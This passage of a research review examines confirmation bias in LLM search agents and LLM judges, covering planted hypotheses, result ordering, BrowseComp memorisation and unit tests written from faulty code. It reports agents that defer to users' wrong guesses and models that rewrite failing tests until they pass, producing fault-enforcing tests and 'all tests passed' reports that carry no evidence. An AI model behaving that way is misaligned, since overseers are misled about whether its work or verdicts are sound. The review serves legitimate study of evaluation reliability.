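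Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from plain repetition of the user's words. A correct hypothesis raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, which gives some support to the repetition explanation, since repeating the right name would have that effect. Given this gain and the loss from a wrong hypothesis, a user would have to be right about 59 per cent of the time before a hypothesis helped Luna more than it hurt. A commercial search engine matches meaning as well as words and would probably return more varied results, although Leung and Urminsky's work with people suggests that narrow queries still get narrow results.

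Including a wrong candidate's name in queries does not always make an agent less likely to find counter-evidence. Opus 5 put the wrong name in 29 per cent of its queries, up from 16 per cent, but retrieved counter-evidence as often as before, presumably because it also ran searches that did not assume an answer.

Qwen3-Next, by contrast, still retrieved counter-evidence in 66 per cent of its runs, but opened it in only 39 per cent of those runs, compared with 77 per cent without the hypothesis. The typical document is only 17 or 18 words long, and a snippet can reveal which candidate it supports. In some cases that look like avoidance, the agent may therefore have read the snippet, given it little weight and left the document unopened.

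Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly found and opened the counter-evidence but still answered wrongly. They could hardly have missed the name in documents this short, so they probably weighed the records wrongly. GLM-5's error rate in such runs shows the clearest change, from 1 per cent without a hypothesis to 25 per cent with one. MiniMax was already wrong in 23 per cent of such runs without a hypothesis, so the hypothesis accounts for only part of its 45 per cent. The percentages also cover only runs that reached this stage, so they show where errors occurred but do not isolate the hypothesis's effect there. The pattern nonetheless resembles the over-trust that Brown and colleagues found in judges.

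For Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the data rule out a loss of more than two points. These three models still failed to retrieve any counter-evidence in roughly 20 to 25 per cent of runs, with or without the hypothesis. Without a hypothesis, seven of the nine models found counter-evidence in 75 or 76 per cent of runs, which suggests that they entered much the same query and that the search tool's ranking determined the rest. A judge could likewise search too little even if it had no confirmation bias.

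### Checking the user's answer or trusting the user

Deference to the user, the rival explanation raised earlier, may account for some of the damage. Shapira and colleagues found that models without search tools followed an unsupported wrong claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Xiao and Yu attributed the planted name only to the user, so they can't tell how much of the damage came from that attribution.

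However, trust in the user predicts the results poorly for at least one model. Sonnet 5 usually adopted the user's suggestion in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, but it lost no detectable accuracy here. It may have kept its accuracy because it could search or because the user openly expressed doubt. The two sets of questions also differ.

Diagnosis agents can face the same pressure. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes an agent that treats a user's suggested cause as a hypothesis to investigate and keeps it separate from the observed evidence. When the prompt included a plausible but wrong cause, the agent chose it in two of ten cases. Ten cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that keeping the suggestion separate does not entirely remove its influence.

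A judge's hypothesis often comes from the answer it is evaluating, and a judge has less reason to trust that answer than an agent has to trust its user. If trust caused most of the damage, judges should be affected less than these agents were. If the damage came from copying the suggested name into the query, judges should be affected about as much, since asking "is this answer right?" tends to lead to the same search. TALE writes its first query without the answer, which would prevent the copying at least at the start.

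### Hypotheses the agents formed themselves

When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were much smaller. Compared with no hypothesis, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, depending on the model. Only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was large enough for Xiao and Yu to detect.

In this version, the closest to a judge that forms its own verdict, holding a hypothesis did not by itself make the agents search badly. But the invented worlds make it a weak test. An agent asked who wrote a book that doesn't exist has nothing to base a guess on, so it will rarely guess the name that the three misleading documents support, and a search for any other name will turn up little support. A judge forms its first impression after reading the work, and its verdict may be one of only two, pass or fail. The record usually contains some support for either. The experiment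 therefore shows that stating a poorly founded guess does little harm, but a wrong impression with a better basis could do more.

Fault diagnosis is a more realistic comparison, though it again involves agents rather than judges. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work out which part of an online service caused a failure. The 375 failures were induced deliberately, so the true causes were known. One of the tools takes a candidate cause from the agent and gathers observations that support it. When the candidate was wrong, Qwen3.7-Plus kept it after 83 per cent of calls to this tool.

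A tool built to collect supporting observations can return little else, so a judge could use it correctly and still find no reason to change its mind. The agent might have kept most of those candidates without the tool, so the 83 per cent doesn't measure how much harm the tool did. In 84 to 95 per cent of the agent's wrong diagnoses, depending on the tools available, the true cause had appeared in its reasoning or its tool inputs.

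Luo and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, in which the agent abandons a correct hypothesis. Another tool ranks the likely causes, and its first choice was correct in more than 80 per cent of runs. When the agent could also look for unusual measurements, it replaced a correct first choice with a wrong one in 9.3 per cent of runs and corrected a wrong first choice in 3.8 per cent. It tended to blame the component with the most striking symptoms, even if the fault had started elsewhere. Telling the agent to doubt the leading hypothesis could make it abandon correct hypotheses more often.

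### The order of the search results

The prompt in Xiao and Yu's experiment on result order contained no hypothesis. One question asks who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow, but the fixed first page of search results showed only one document for each name, in either order. The agent could make three calls in total to search and read.

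Putting the wrong document first raised the share of runs in which the agent chose the wrong name by 8 percentage points for GLM-5, 26 for Opus 5, 46 for Sol and 66 for MiniMax. The effect depended heavily on the set-up. In earlier versions with different rules for the call limit and the first page, the increase for Opus 5 ranged from 7 to 36 points. Agents could also decline to choose, and GLM-5 did so in 89 per cent of its runs, so the order of the documents could have little effect on how often it chose the wrong name.

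The limit of three calls makes these results weaker evidence of bias than they seem. An agent that searches once and opens both relevant documents has one source for each name, and in the example that Xiao and Yu print, neither text gives a reason to prefer one name over the other. Haiku 4.5 did this in one recorded run and reported that the sources conflicted. An agent that instead gives the name it read first may only be breaking a tie. Sol's behaviour fits this explanation. When the wrong document came first, Sol opened the correct one in 193 runs and still gave the wrong name in 69 per cent of them. But in the hypothesis experiment, where first-hand records could settle the question, it almost never gave the wrong name after opening the counter-evidence.

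The tie also complicates the comparison with models that received all the evidence at once, only one of which showed a detectable order effect. Those models had three documents supporting one name and two supporting the other. That majority, rather than the absence of a search, may have kept them from choosing the wrong name. Some also avoided the wrong name by not answering, as GLM-5 did in about two thirds of these runs.

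Opus 5's errors had a simpler pattern. It never ended on the wrong name in the 58 runs in which it opened the correct document, but it did so in 43 per cent of the 142 runs in which it did not open it. A judge with the same habit could avoid such errors by opening one more result.

Order also affects what agents read when the documents are real. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, a separate group, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), had two open-weight models search the studies behind 200 systematic reviews. The group scored the direction of each study's evidence from −1 to 1. Listing the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of the studies an agent opened by about 0.24. This score measures the evidence the agents gathered, not their conclusions, but a judge that reads a slanted sample will have trouble reaching a balanced verdict.

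Agents may stop searching before they reach results that would correct their first impression. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents, which have to find the best product that meets a request. In a version where the best product was deep in the results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

### A history of failed work

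In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu gave a search agent a record of unsuccessful searches. One question asks which organization the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials founded. The route to the answer goes through one of the delegations, while searching the organizing committee leads to a dead end. The agent's history contained ten invented steps investigating the committee, ten steps of the same length among irrelevant documents, or nothing. The agent then had 12 calls of its own, and Xiao and Yu checked whether any of its searches returned mostly documents from the route to the answer.

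Qwen3-Next found the productive route in every run without a history, in 87 per cent of runs with the irrelevant history, and in 23.5 per cent with the dead-end history. Compared with the irrelevant history, the dead-end history reduced switching by between 4 and 17 points in seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax. Fable 5 is missing from this comparison because its safety filter blocked the invented histories.

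In people, reluctance to abandon a failing course is called the sunk-cost effect, and it is usually explained in part by personal responsibility for the earlier effort. That explanation doesn't fit the agents well. Xiao and Yu detected no difference when they attributed the same work to a previous assistant, and Qwen3-Next switched slightly less often in that case. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) likewise found no sunk-cost effect in GPT-OSS-120B's responses to written investment-style dilemmas, compared with an effect of about 35 points in people.

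The wording of an agent's history may matter more than the amount of work it records. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Telling them not to repeat it didn't help, but replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of the failure stopped the repetition completely. If Qwen3-Next was copying its old queries in a similar way, a developer could try replacing a judge's unsuccessful checks with a summary before it continues, though nobody has tested this on the dead-end histories.

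### Two instructions

Xiao and Yu tried two one-line additions to the system prompt on six of the models, always with the user supplying a wrong hypothesis. The first is a falsification prompt: "Before giving a final answer, explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis." The second tells the agent to "open and read at least one source supporting each candidate answer you have seen" before it answers. Unlike Think-in-Opposites in the number games, neither addition explains how to construct a contrary test.

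The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no added instruction.

| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opened | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
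| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to seek contrary evidence helped most where the agent had failed to find or open that evidence. With it, Sol recovered almost all of the 42 points it had lost. The instruction to read both sides helped the GPT models about half as much, perhaps because it is worded to apply only to candidates the agent has already seen. An agent whose results all name Corvane can follow that instruction without searching further.

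Qwen3-Next was leaving retrieved counter-evidence unopened, so the instruction to read both sides should have helped it most. That instruction had no detectable effect on whether it opened this evidence or on its accuracy, but the instruction to search improved both. A developer who knows at which stage a judge fails therefore can't assume that an instruction aimed at that stage will work.

GLM-5 gained 30 points with the instruction after losing only 21 to the wrong hypothesis, so the instruction must have done more than undo the suggestion. GLM-5 declined to choose in about a fifth of its runs, with or without the wrong hypothesis. The instruction mentions its "current leading hypothesis", which may have pushed it to pick one. GLM-5 also gained when asked to state its own hypothesis, which fits this explanation, but Xiao and Yu didn't test it by giving the instruction to agents without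 a planted hypothesis.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, possibly because the instruction applies to whatever the agent currently believes. An agent that has already moved to Vantiel will look for evidence against Vantiel, and each of these worlds contains three documents that provide it. More searching then helps only if the agent can tell better records from worse ones, and MiniMax was the weakest of the nine at this once it had opened the counter-evidence.

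The same risk applies to a correct hypothesis, but the experiment didn't measure it because every run with an added instruction began from a wrong one. Most of a good judge's first impressions are right, so before adopting a falsification prompt, a developer would need to know how many correct verdicts it overturns. Brown and colleagues did a similar count, recording harmful flips as well as helpful ones. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory and don't recommend either instruction as a general remedy.

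Another approach uses more compute and has separate agents challenge the candidate answers. In *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a searcher proposes candidates, and each goes to a falsifier that starts with a fresh context and searches for contradictions and unmet conditions. The falsifier then reports whether the candidate should be rejected, survives or remains uncertain. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B in both roles and no special training, the average score on five search benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of that gain came from a benchmark that rewards collecting many facts, where extra searching would help anyway, and the score on another benchmark, a test of general assistants, fell from 65.0 to 62.1.

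Dou and colleagues then trained the model on searches that included falsifiers' reports, rewarding useful individual steps as well as correct final answers. The average rose to 64.7, and dropped to 52.8 when they removed the falsifier. Apparently, a small model needs training to act on a report that contradicts it, and an instruction in the prompt isn't enough.

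## Search agents that check their own guesses

In Xiao and Yu's invented worlds, no agent could have the answer before it searched. On real questions, a model may already have an answer memorized and search only for evidence that supports it. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tests how often search agents do this, though its agents answer questions rather than judge others' work.

The tests mainly use BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question contains several obscure clues about a person or institution, and the answer is the name.

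### Three tests of where answers come from

In the first test, six models had no tools and were told to answer from memory, guessing if unsure. Each model had four attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5 per cent of BrowseComp, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lowest of the six, solved 20.4 per cent. With tools, MiniMax scored about 73 per cent and DeepSeek about 70 per cent, so searching accounted for far more of DeepSeek's score.

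These models may have known the facts or seen the answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, cite a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes the agent software used in these tests, allows for both explanations when a model scores well without tools. By contrast, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested small GPT-5 models and open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed document library. Without search, nearly all of them scored close to zero.

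The second test used that library. The experimenters removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The agents could search as usual.

| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with search, support removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
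| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't help than with no tool. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search to confirm their hypotheses, and argues that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer even when it finds no support for it.

But an agent bent on confirming its guess would have kept it after an unsuccessful search. MiniMax lost more than four fifths of its score, which suggests that it dropped most of its correct guesses. A real check should work this way, because the agents couldn't know that someone had removed the evidence, and in a complete library a failure to find support does count against a guess. The prompts may also explain part of the drop. Models were instructed to make their "best educated guess" in the first test, while most of them were instructed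 to avoid "unsupported speculation" in the standard search prompt. An agent that declined to answer scored the same as one misled by a hard negative, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

The third test classified each query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, or retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60 per cent late in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 per cent of the time.

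The second figure is more worrying because it means that agents often retrieve evidence for the right answer and don't use it. The first is harder to interpret because model-originated queries include searches for rival candidates that the model thought of, and such a search may be the best test available.

### Questions too recent to remember

The researchers then built a benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, whose questions models can't answer from memory. Question writers started from records less than 90 days old in six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. Filters removed widely reported events, which models might pick up in late training, and facts that could still change. Each question needed at least one clue from the 90-day window, and reviewers dropped it if they could find older pages to replace all the recent ones. They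 also dropped any question that one of three testers solved within half an hour, which left 335 questions.

The answer can be old. One question asks for the year of a flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. To identify the tool, the solver has to find a server flaw disclosed in 2026, then look for a flaw of the same type with a severity score 0.7 points higher.

Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2 per cent. The table gives their scores with tools, averaged over four attempts.

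| Model | BrowseComp | *LiveBrowseComp* | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
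| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The average fell from 64 to 36. The abstract reports drops of 25 to 40 points, but the drops in the full results range from 14 to 36.

The new questions don't seem harder for people. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30 per cent of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31 per cent of the new ones. Agents solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, as if they only needed to confirm an answer, but they solved few of the new questions that quickly.

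Still, loss of memory may not explain the whole drop, since MiniMax solved about twice as many questions from memory as GLM 5.1 or Kimi-K2.6, yet all three lost between 31 and 34 points. Some of the BrowseComp scores may also come from a different set-up than the *LiveBrowseComp* scores. The scores for DeepSeek v3.2, 51.4 on BrowseComp and 65.0 on the Chinese version, match those that Wang and colleagues took from developers' published results. Developers often use software that summarizes earlier steps so that an agent can search for longer, and the *LiveBrowseComp* runs did not use it.

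Wang and colleagues found a similar drop on their own questions about events in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2 per cent on the English set with tools and 9.0 per cent without. DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 23 to 28 points lower on these questions than on BrowseComp, but that comparison is unfair to them because all three were on the panel of six models used to screen the questions, and the screening removed any question that all six solved.

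### One question, two searches

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, gave several models the same keyword search tool and compared their queries on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 69.8 per cent. Both models sometimes searched for a candidate with little evidence for it. When the result was weak, GPT-5.5 tended to drop the candidate and return to the clues in the question, while Opus often kept querying the same candidate, which Hsu and colleagues call premature branch commitment.

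One question asks which school an artist mentioned in an interview in November 2019. The artist called their own style "eclectic" and social media "dangerous", and grew up in a town of about 114,000 people whose name first appeared in its current spelling around 1316. The table shows five queries from each model, and queries in the same row don't correspond to each other.

| GPT-5.5, mostly evidence-led | Claude Opus 4.7, mostly guess-led |
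|---|---|
| "social media is dangerous" "Instagram" "Twitter" "interview" "2019" artist | interview November 2019 style "eclectic" social media "dangerous" |
| "grew up in Warrington" artist "eclectic" "social media" "dangerous" | Renato Paris CICAS interview eclectic dangerous |
| "current spelling" "first appeared" "1316" town population 114000 | Renato Paris Tom Misch keyboards Italy |
| "grew up in Crawley" "social media" "dangerous" "eclectic" | "grew up in Forlì" musician artist |
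| "Dani Sylvia" "eclectic" "social media" "dangerous" "school" | "Renato Paris" ICMP BIMM Tech Music School Berklee Trinity |

GPT-5.5 also guessed, using two queries on Warrington although nothing it had found pointed there. Its next query named no candidate, so any town that fitted the clue could come up. That query led it to Crawley and then to the right artist, Dani Sylvia.

Opus took the name Renato Paris from the title of a document in its first results. Most of its later queries added details to that guess, including an Italian town and a list of music schools. It looked up Forlì's population and name history, which could have counted against the guess, and searched for the interview's phrases again a few times. But it never searched for a town that matched the population and spelling clues.

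The origin test would misclassify this case, because an agent can get stuck on a candidate from a search result as easily as on one from memory. Renato Paris first appeared in a search result, so the test would count Opus's queries about him as retrieval-originated, while it would count the Warrington queries as GPT-5.5's own invention.

Hsu and colleagues looked at questions where GPT-5.5 did better, and they don't say how often either pattern occurred. Opus also ran about half as many searches per question as GPT-5.5 (6.8 against 13.5), so stopping early may explain part of the accuracy gap.

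### When it makes sense to guess first

Guessing and then checking can save a lot of work. Suppose it takes 2 tool calls to check a guess and 20 to find the answer from scratch. If p is the chance that the guess is right, and the check always gives the correct result, guessing first takes

2 + (1 − p) × 20

calls on average. That is fewer than 20 whenever p is above 10 per cent. Most models in the first test would pass that bar easily, and BrowseComp suits the method because a wrong candidate has several clues to fail on.

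The saving depends on a check that wrong guesses can fail. Suppose 40 per cent of guesses are right and the check always passes those. If it also passes 5 per cent of the wrong ones, 93 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If it passes 90 per cent of the wrong ones, only 43 per cent are right, so the check adds citations but barely improves accuracy. Routine and edge-case tests for a program differ in diagnostic value in the same way.

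Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, measured how many of an agent's queries on BrowseComp investigated a specific candidate answer and how often the agent changed direction. Agents that pursued candidates but seldom changed direction succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and agents that changed direction often but rarely named a candidate succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Agents that did both had the highest success rate. This is only a correlation, and an easy question may help an agent to do both.

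Zhou and colleagues then built a system that proposes up to five hypotheses, gives each to a separate search, and compares the evidence before choosing. It instructs each search to treat its hypothesis as only a starting point. On a small subset of BrowseComp, the system raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent. However, running five ordinary searches and choosing the most confident answer scored 58.3 per cent. If the subset had 60 questions, which would fit these scores, the two methods differ by one question. The hypotheses mainly reduced the number of tool calls, which was 29 per cent lower than with five ordinary searches.

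A poor first guess misleads a search agent more than a good one. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write research reports starting from either the most or the least plausible of five competing beliefs. Later evidence overturned 24 per cent of the conclusions the agent accepted when it started from the most plausible belief, and 46 per cent when it started from the least plausible.

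An agent that guesses an answer and then checks it is rationalizing if none of its queries could turn up a rival answer. For example, an agent that searches only for "Renato Paris" and a list of music schools may learn where he studied, but it won't learn that the interview was with somebody else.

### A judge that already believes the claim

None of these experiments involved a judge, so applying them to judges is an inference. A fact-checking judge has often learned something in training about the claim it has to evaluate. For old, well-documented claims, what it learned will usually be right, and a quick check is reasonable. Relying on it is riskier when the claim is recent or when the judge is the same model that wrote the answer. If the same model did both, the claim and the judge's expectation may come from the same error in training, so their agreement is weak evidence that the claim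 is right.

A strong memory can also protect a judge from bad sources. When Rousseau and colleagues made every relevant search result false, GPT-5-mini still answered 60 per cent of an older set of Wikipedia questions correctly. But the same resistance would keep a judge from correcting an outdated belief after reading an accurate page.

Developers could adapt the first two tests to find out whether a judge's searches affect its verdicts. They would collect recent claims, some true and some false, and ask the judge for a verdict on each with and without tools. If the tools seldom corrected a wrong verdict, the searches would add little. Developers could then remove the documents that support the true claims. A judge that still passed those claims, instead of reporting that it couldn't verify them, would be relying on memory.

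Checking the judge's citations won't reveal the problem, because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, every citation in a report can be accurate even though the agent read a one-sided selection of documents. A developer would also have to read the queries and check that at least one left the answer open, as TALE's first query does.

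## Unit tests written from the code they are meant to check

A judge can evaluate a program by writing a test and running it, but it has to state the correct output in advance. If it works out that output by reading the program, the test only checks that the program behaves as written, so a bug can pass. The models in the experiments below wrote tests but did not act as judges, so applying the results to judges is an inference. Judges are in a similar position, though, because they normally read the program they are evaluating.

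### The test oracle problem

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. The part that specifies the expected output is called the test oracle. A computer can generate thousands of inputs, but it can't determine which outputs are right without information about what the program is meant to do. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Older test generators such as EvoSuite avoid it by running the program and recording whatever it returns as the expected output. Their tests can catch later changes in behaviour, but not faults that were already in the program when the tests were generated.

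Language models seemed to offer a way out, since they can read a description of the task or guess a programmer's intention from a function's name. But they can also copy the program. Suppose the specification is "return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n", and the code is:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    return sum(range(1, n))
```

Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so `sum_to(5)` adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns 10 instead of 15. If a model works out the test's expected value by tracing the code, it will get 10 and the test will pass. Working from the specification gives 15, so the test will fail, which exposes the fault.

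| Test | Faulty program | Correct program | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum_to(5) == 15` | fails | passes | discriminative |
| `sum_to(5) == 10` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `sum_to(0) == 0` | passes | passes | weak |
| `sum_to(5) == 20` | fails | fails | invalid |

A discriminative test is a valid test that a correct program passes and the faulty program fails. The other three labels come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026). If a model always copies the expected output from the program, its tests pass whether the program is right or wrong, so a pass has a diagnostic value of 1. A fault-enforcing test also causes a problem later, because it fails as soon as somebody fixes the program.

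Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, give an example from a widely used Java library. A method that compares two pieces of text should return true for "abc" and "abc" even when Java stores them as different types of object, but a faulty version returned false. A model given the faulty version wrote a test asserting that the two were not equal, while the same model given the corrected version asserted that they were.

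### The first measurement

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure this effect systematically. They asked 11 models to write tests for short Python tasks from three benchmarks and varied what the prompt contained. The faulty programs were failed attempts by the same set of models. Accuracy is the share of tests that a correct program passes. The last column shows how many of the faulty programs the correct tests caught.

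| The prompt contained | Accuracy, HumanEval | Accuracy, MBPP | Accuracy, APPS | Faults caught, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 78.3% | 71.9% | 67.1% | 81.3% |
| Description and correct code | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% | 87.4% |
| Description and faulty code | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% | 75.0% |
| Correct code | 64.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Faulty code | 57.2% | 46.1% | 37.6% | 53.3% |

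On HumanEval, accuracy fell from 80.4 to 57.1 per cent when the code next to the description was wrong. The models also did far worse with the full description and faulty code than with the full description alone. In every condition except faulty code alone, about 95 per cent or more of GPT-4's incorrect tests had the wrong expected output (the oracle). With faulty code alone, about half of its incorrect tests had unsuitable inputs.

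When the prompt contained faulty code, adding the description did not improve accuracy, but it raised the share of faults caught from 53 to 75 per cent. One good test is enough to catch a fault, so a set of tests can score well on this measure and still contain many wrong ones. Huang and colleagues counted only tests that they had already found to be correct. A judge couldn't sort its tests this way without a correct program to run them on.

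For real-world code, they report that the models caught 13.5 per cent of bugs after seeing the corrected code and 7.1 per cent after seeing the faulty code, with no description in either case. This result is much weaker. It covers only 41 of the 993 tasks they tried, because the models wrote no correct tests for most of the others. The averages therefore amount to between five and six bugs caught with the corrected code and about three with the faulty code. GPT-4 Turbo and one Claude 3 model account for about four fifths of the difference, while five of the 11 models show no difference. A bug also counts as caught only if all the model's tests for that task are correct. Without that condition, the rates are 35 and 31 per cent.

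The models' own faulty code misled them less than faulty code from elsewhere. Replacing correct code with faulty code lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on average when the code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. Individual models varied widely. On HumanEval, GPT-4 lost 16 points with its own faulty code and none with faulty code from elsewhere. The average difference is smaller if a task counts only when all its tests are correct, with losses of about 20 points for code from elsewhere and 15 for the model's own. Even a small loss doesn't make a model a good independent check on itself, because a model that misunderstands a task may write wrong tests whatever code it is given.

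### Newer models and their own code

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used newer ones, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and took the faulty programs from the models' own attempts. For each task they kept the fault that the fewest reference tests exposed. Tests that the models wrote before any code caught about 25 per cent of these faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written after the faulty code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference.

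This is compatible with the earlier finding about self-written code, because Huang and colleagues compared a model's own code with other people's, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues compared it with no code. A model's own faulty code can mislead it less than other people's faulty code does and still make its tests worse than they would be with no code.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested whether models could tell if a given oracle was correct, which is the task closest to judging. With the whole class and its documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o mini accepted 60 per cent of correct oracles when the code was right and 47 per cent when it was faulty. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 55 to 39 per cent. A judge that behaves like this will sometimes decide that a correct test is wrong when a faulty program fails it.

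However, faulty code may have made the models more likely to answer "incorrect" to every oracle, whether or not it matched the code. They also rejected more of the wrong oracles when the code was faulty, with DeepSeek V3's rejections rising from 81 to 96 per cent. The experiment would have been more informative if the wrong oracles had described exactly what the faulty code did.

### Fault-enforcing tests in a growing project

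Developers also use models to write regression tests, which record how a program behaves so that a later change can't break it unnoticed. Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 real changes to three Python projects and planted small faults that the projects' existing tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code, with up to six turns to revise each test until it passed and ran the relevant lines.

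| Type of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. Between 37 and 57 per cent of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3 to 9 per cent of the discriminative ones.

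The procedure itself favours fault-enforcing tests. If a test caught the fault, it failed, and the model had to keep changing it. Such a test survived only if the model ran out of turns before making it pass, and the usual tools would then have discarded it. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that this rule explains part of the gap, but the experiment can't show how much. A judge would have the same problem if it treated every failed test as a mistake in the test and rewrote it until it passed.

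They then followed the fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later changes to each project. By the end, 83 to 91 per cent still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, a developer had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The tests persisted partly because the experimenters put the fault back into every later version and nobody edited the tests. Still, the results show that ordinary development rarely exposes a bad oracle by accident. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36 per cent of cases for SciPy, 8 per cent for pandas and 6 per cent for Qiskit.

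### Coverage and mutation scores

Developers often assess a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code the tests run, or by its mutation score, the share of small planted faults they catch. Zhao and colleagues checked whether these measures predict how many real bugs the tests find. They collected more than 100,000 tests written by 11 models for 318 Java methods, each with a faulty and a corrected version.

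When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, coverage was useful for comparing models. Across 13 model configurations, average branch coverage (how many outcomes of the program's decisions the tests exercise) had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs caught. The correlation was weak among tests by a single model, and it was weak in every comparison when the models wrote tests from the faulty code. Mutation scores don't apply to tests written from faulty code, because the method starts from tests that all pass, which excludes any test that has found the bug.

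In the `sum_to` example, the test that expects the value 10 runs every line of the function, so it has full coverage. A judge's report of "all tests passed, 100 per cent coverage" may therefore provide no evidence about whether the program is correct.

### Writing tests from the specification alone

Hiding the program from whoever writes the tests is a form of blinding. A model can't copy an output from code it hasn't seen.

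Correct code can help, though, so whether to hide the code depends on how often programs are wrong. On HumanEval, adding correct code to the description raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding faulty code lowered it by 21.2. Showing the code therefore improves average accuracy only if more than 91 per cent of programs are correct. The threshold is 88 per cent on MBPP, and on APPS even correct code didn't help. These models are old and the thresholds will have changed, but when a judge has to separate good programs from bad, the share of correct programs will often be well below them.

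Many programs have no written specification. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, have a model write one from the code:

1. The model describes what the method is meant to do, without quoting the code. In a stronger version, it first looks for logical mistakes and missing checks, then describes the corrected behaviour.
2. The description replaces the body of the method in the prompt, and a model writes the tests from it.

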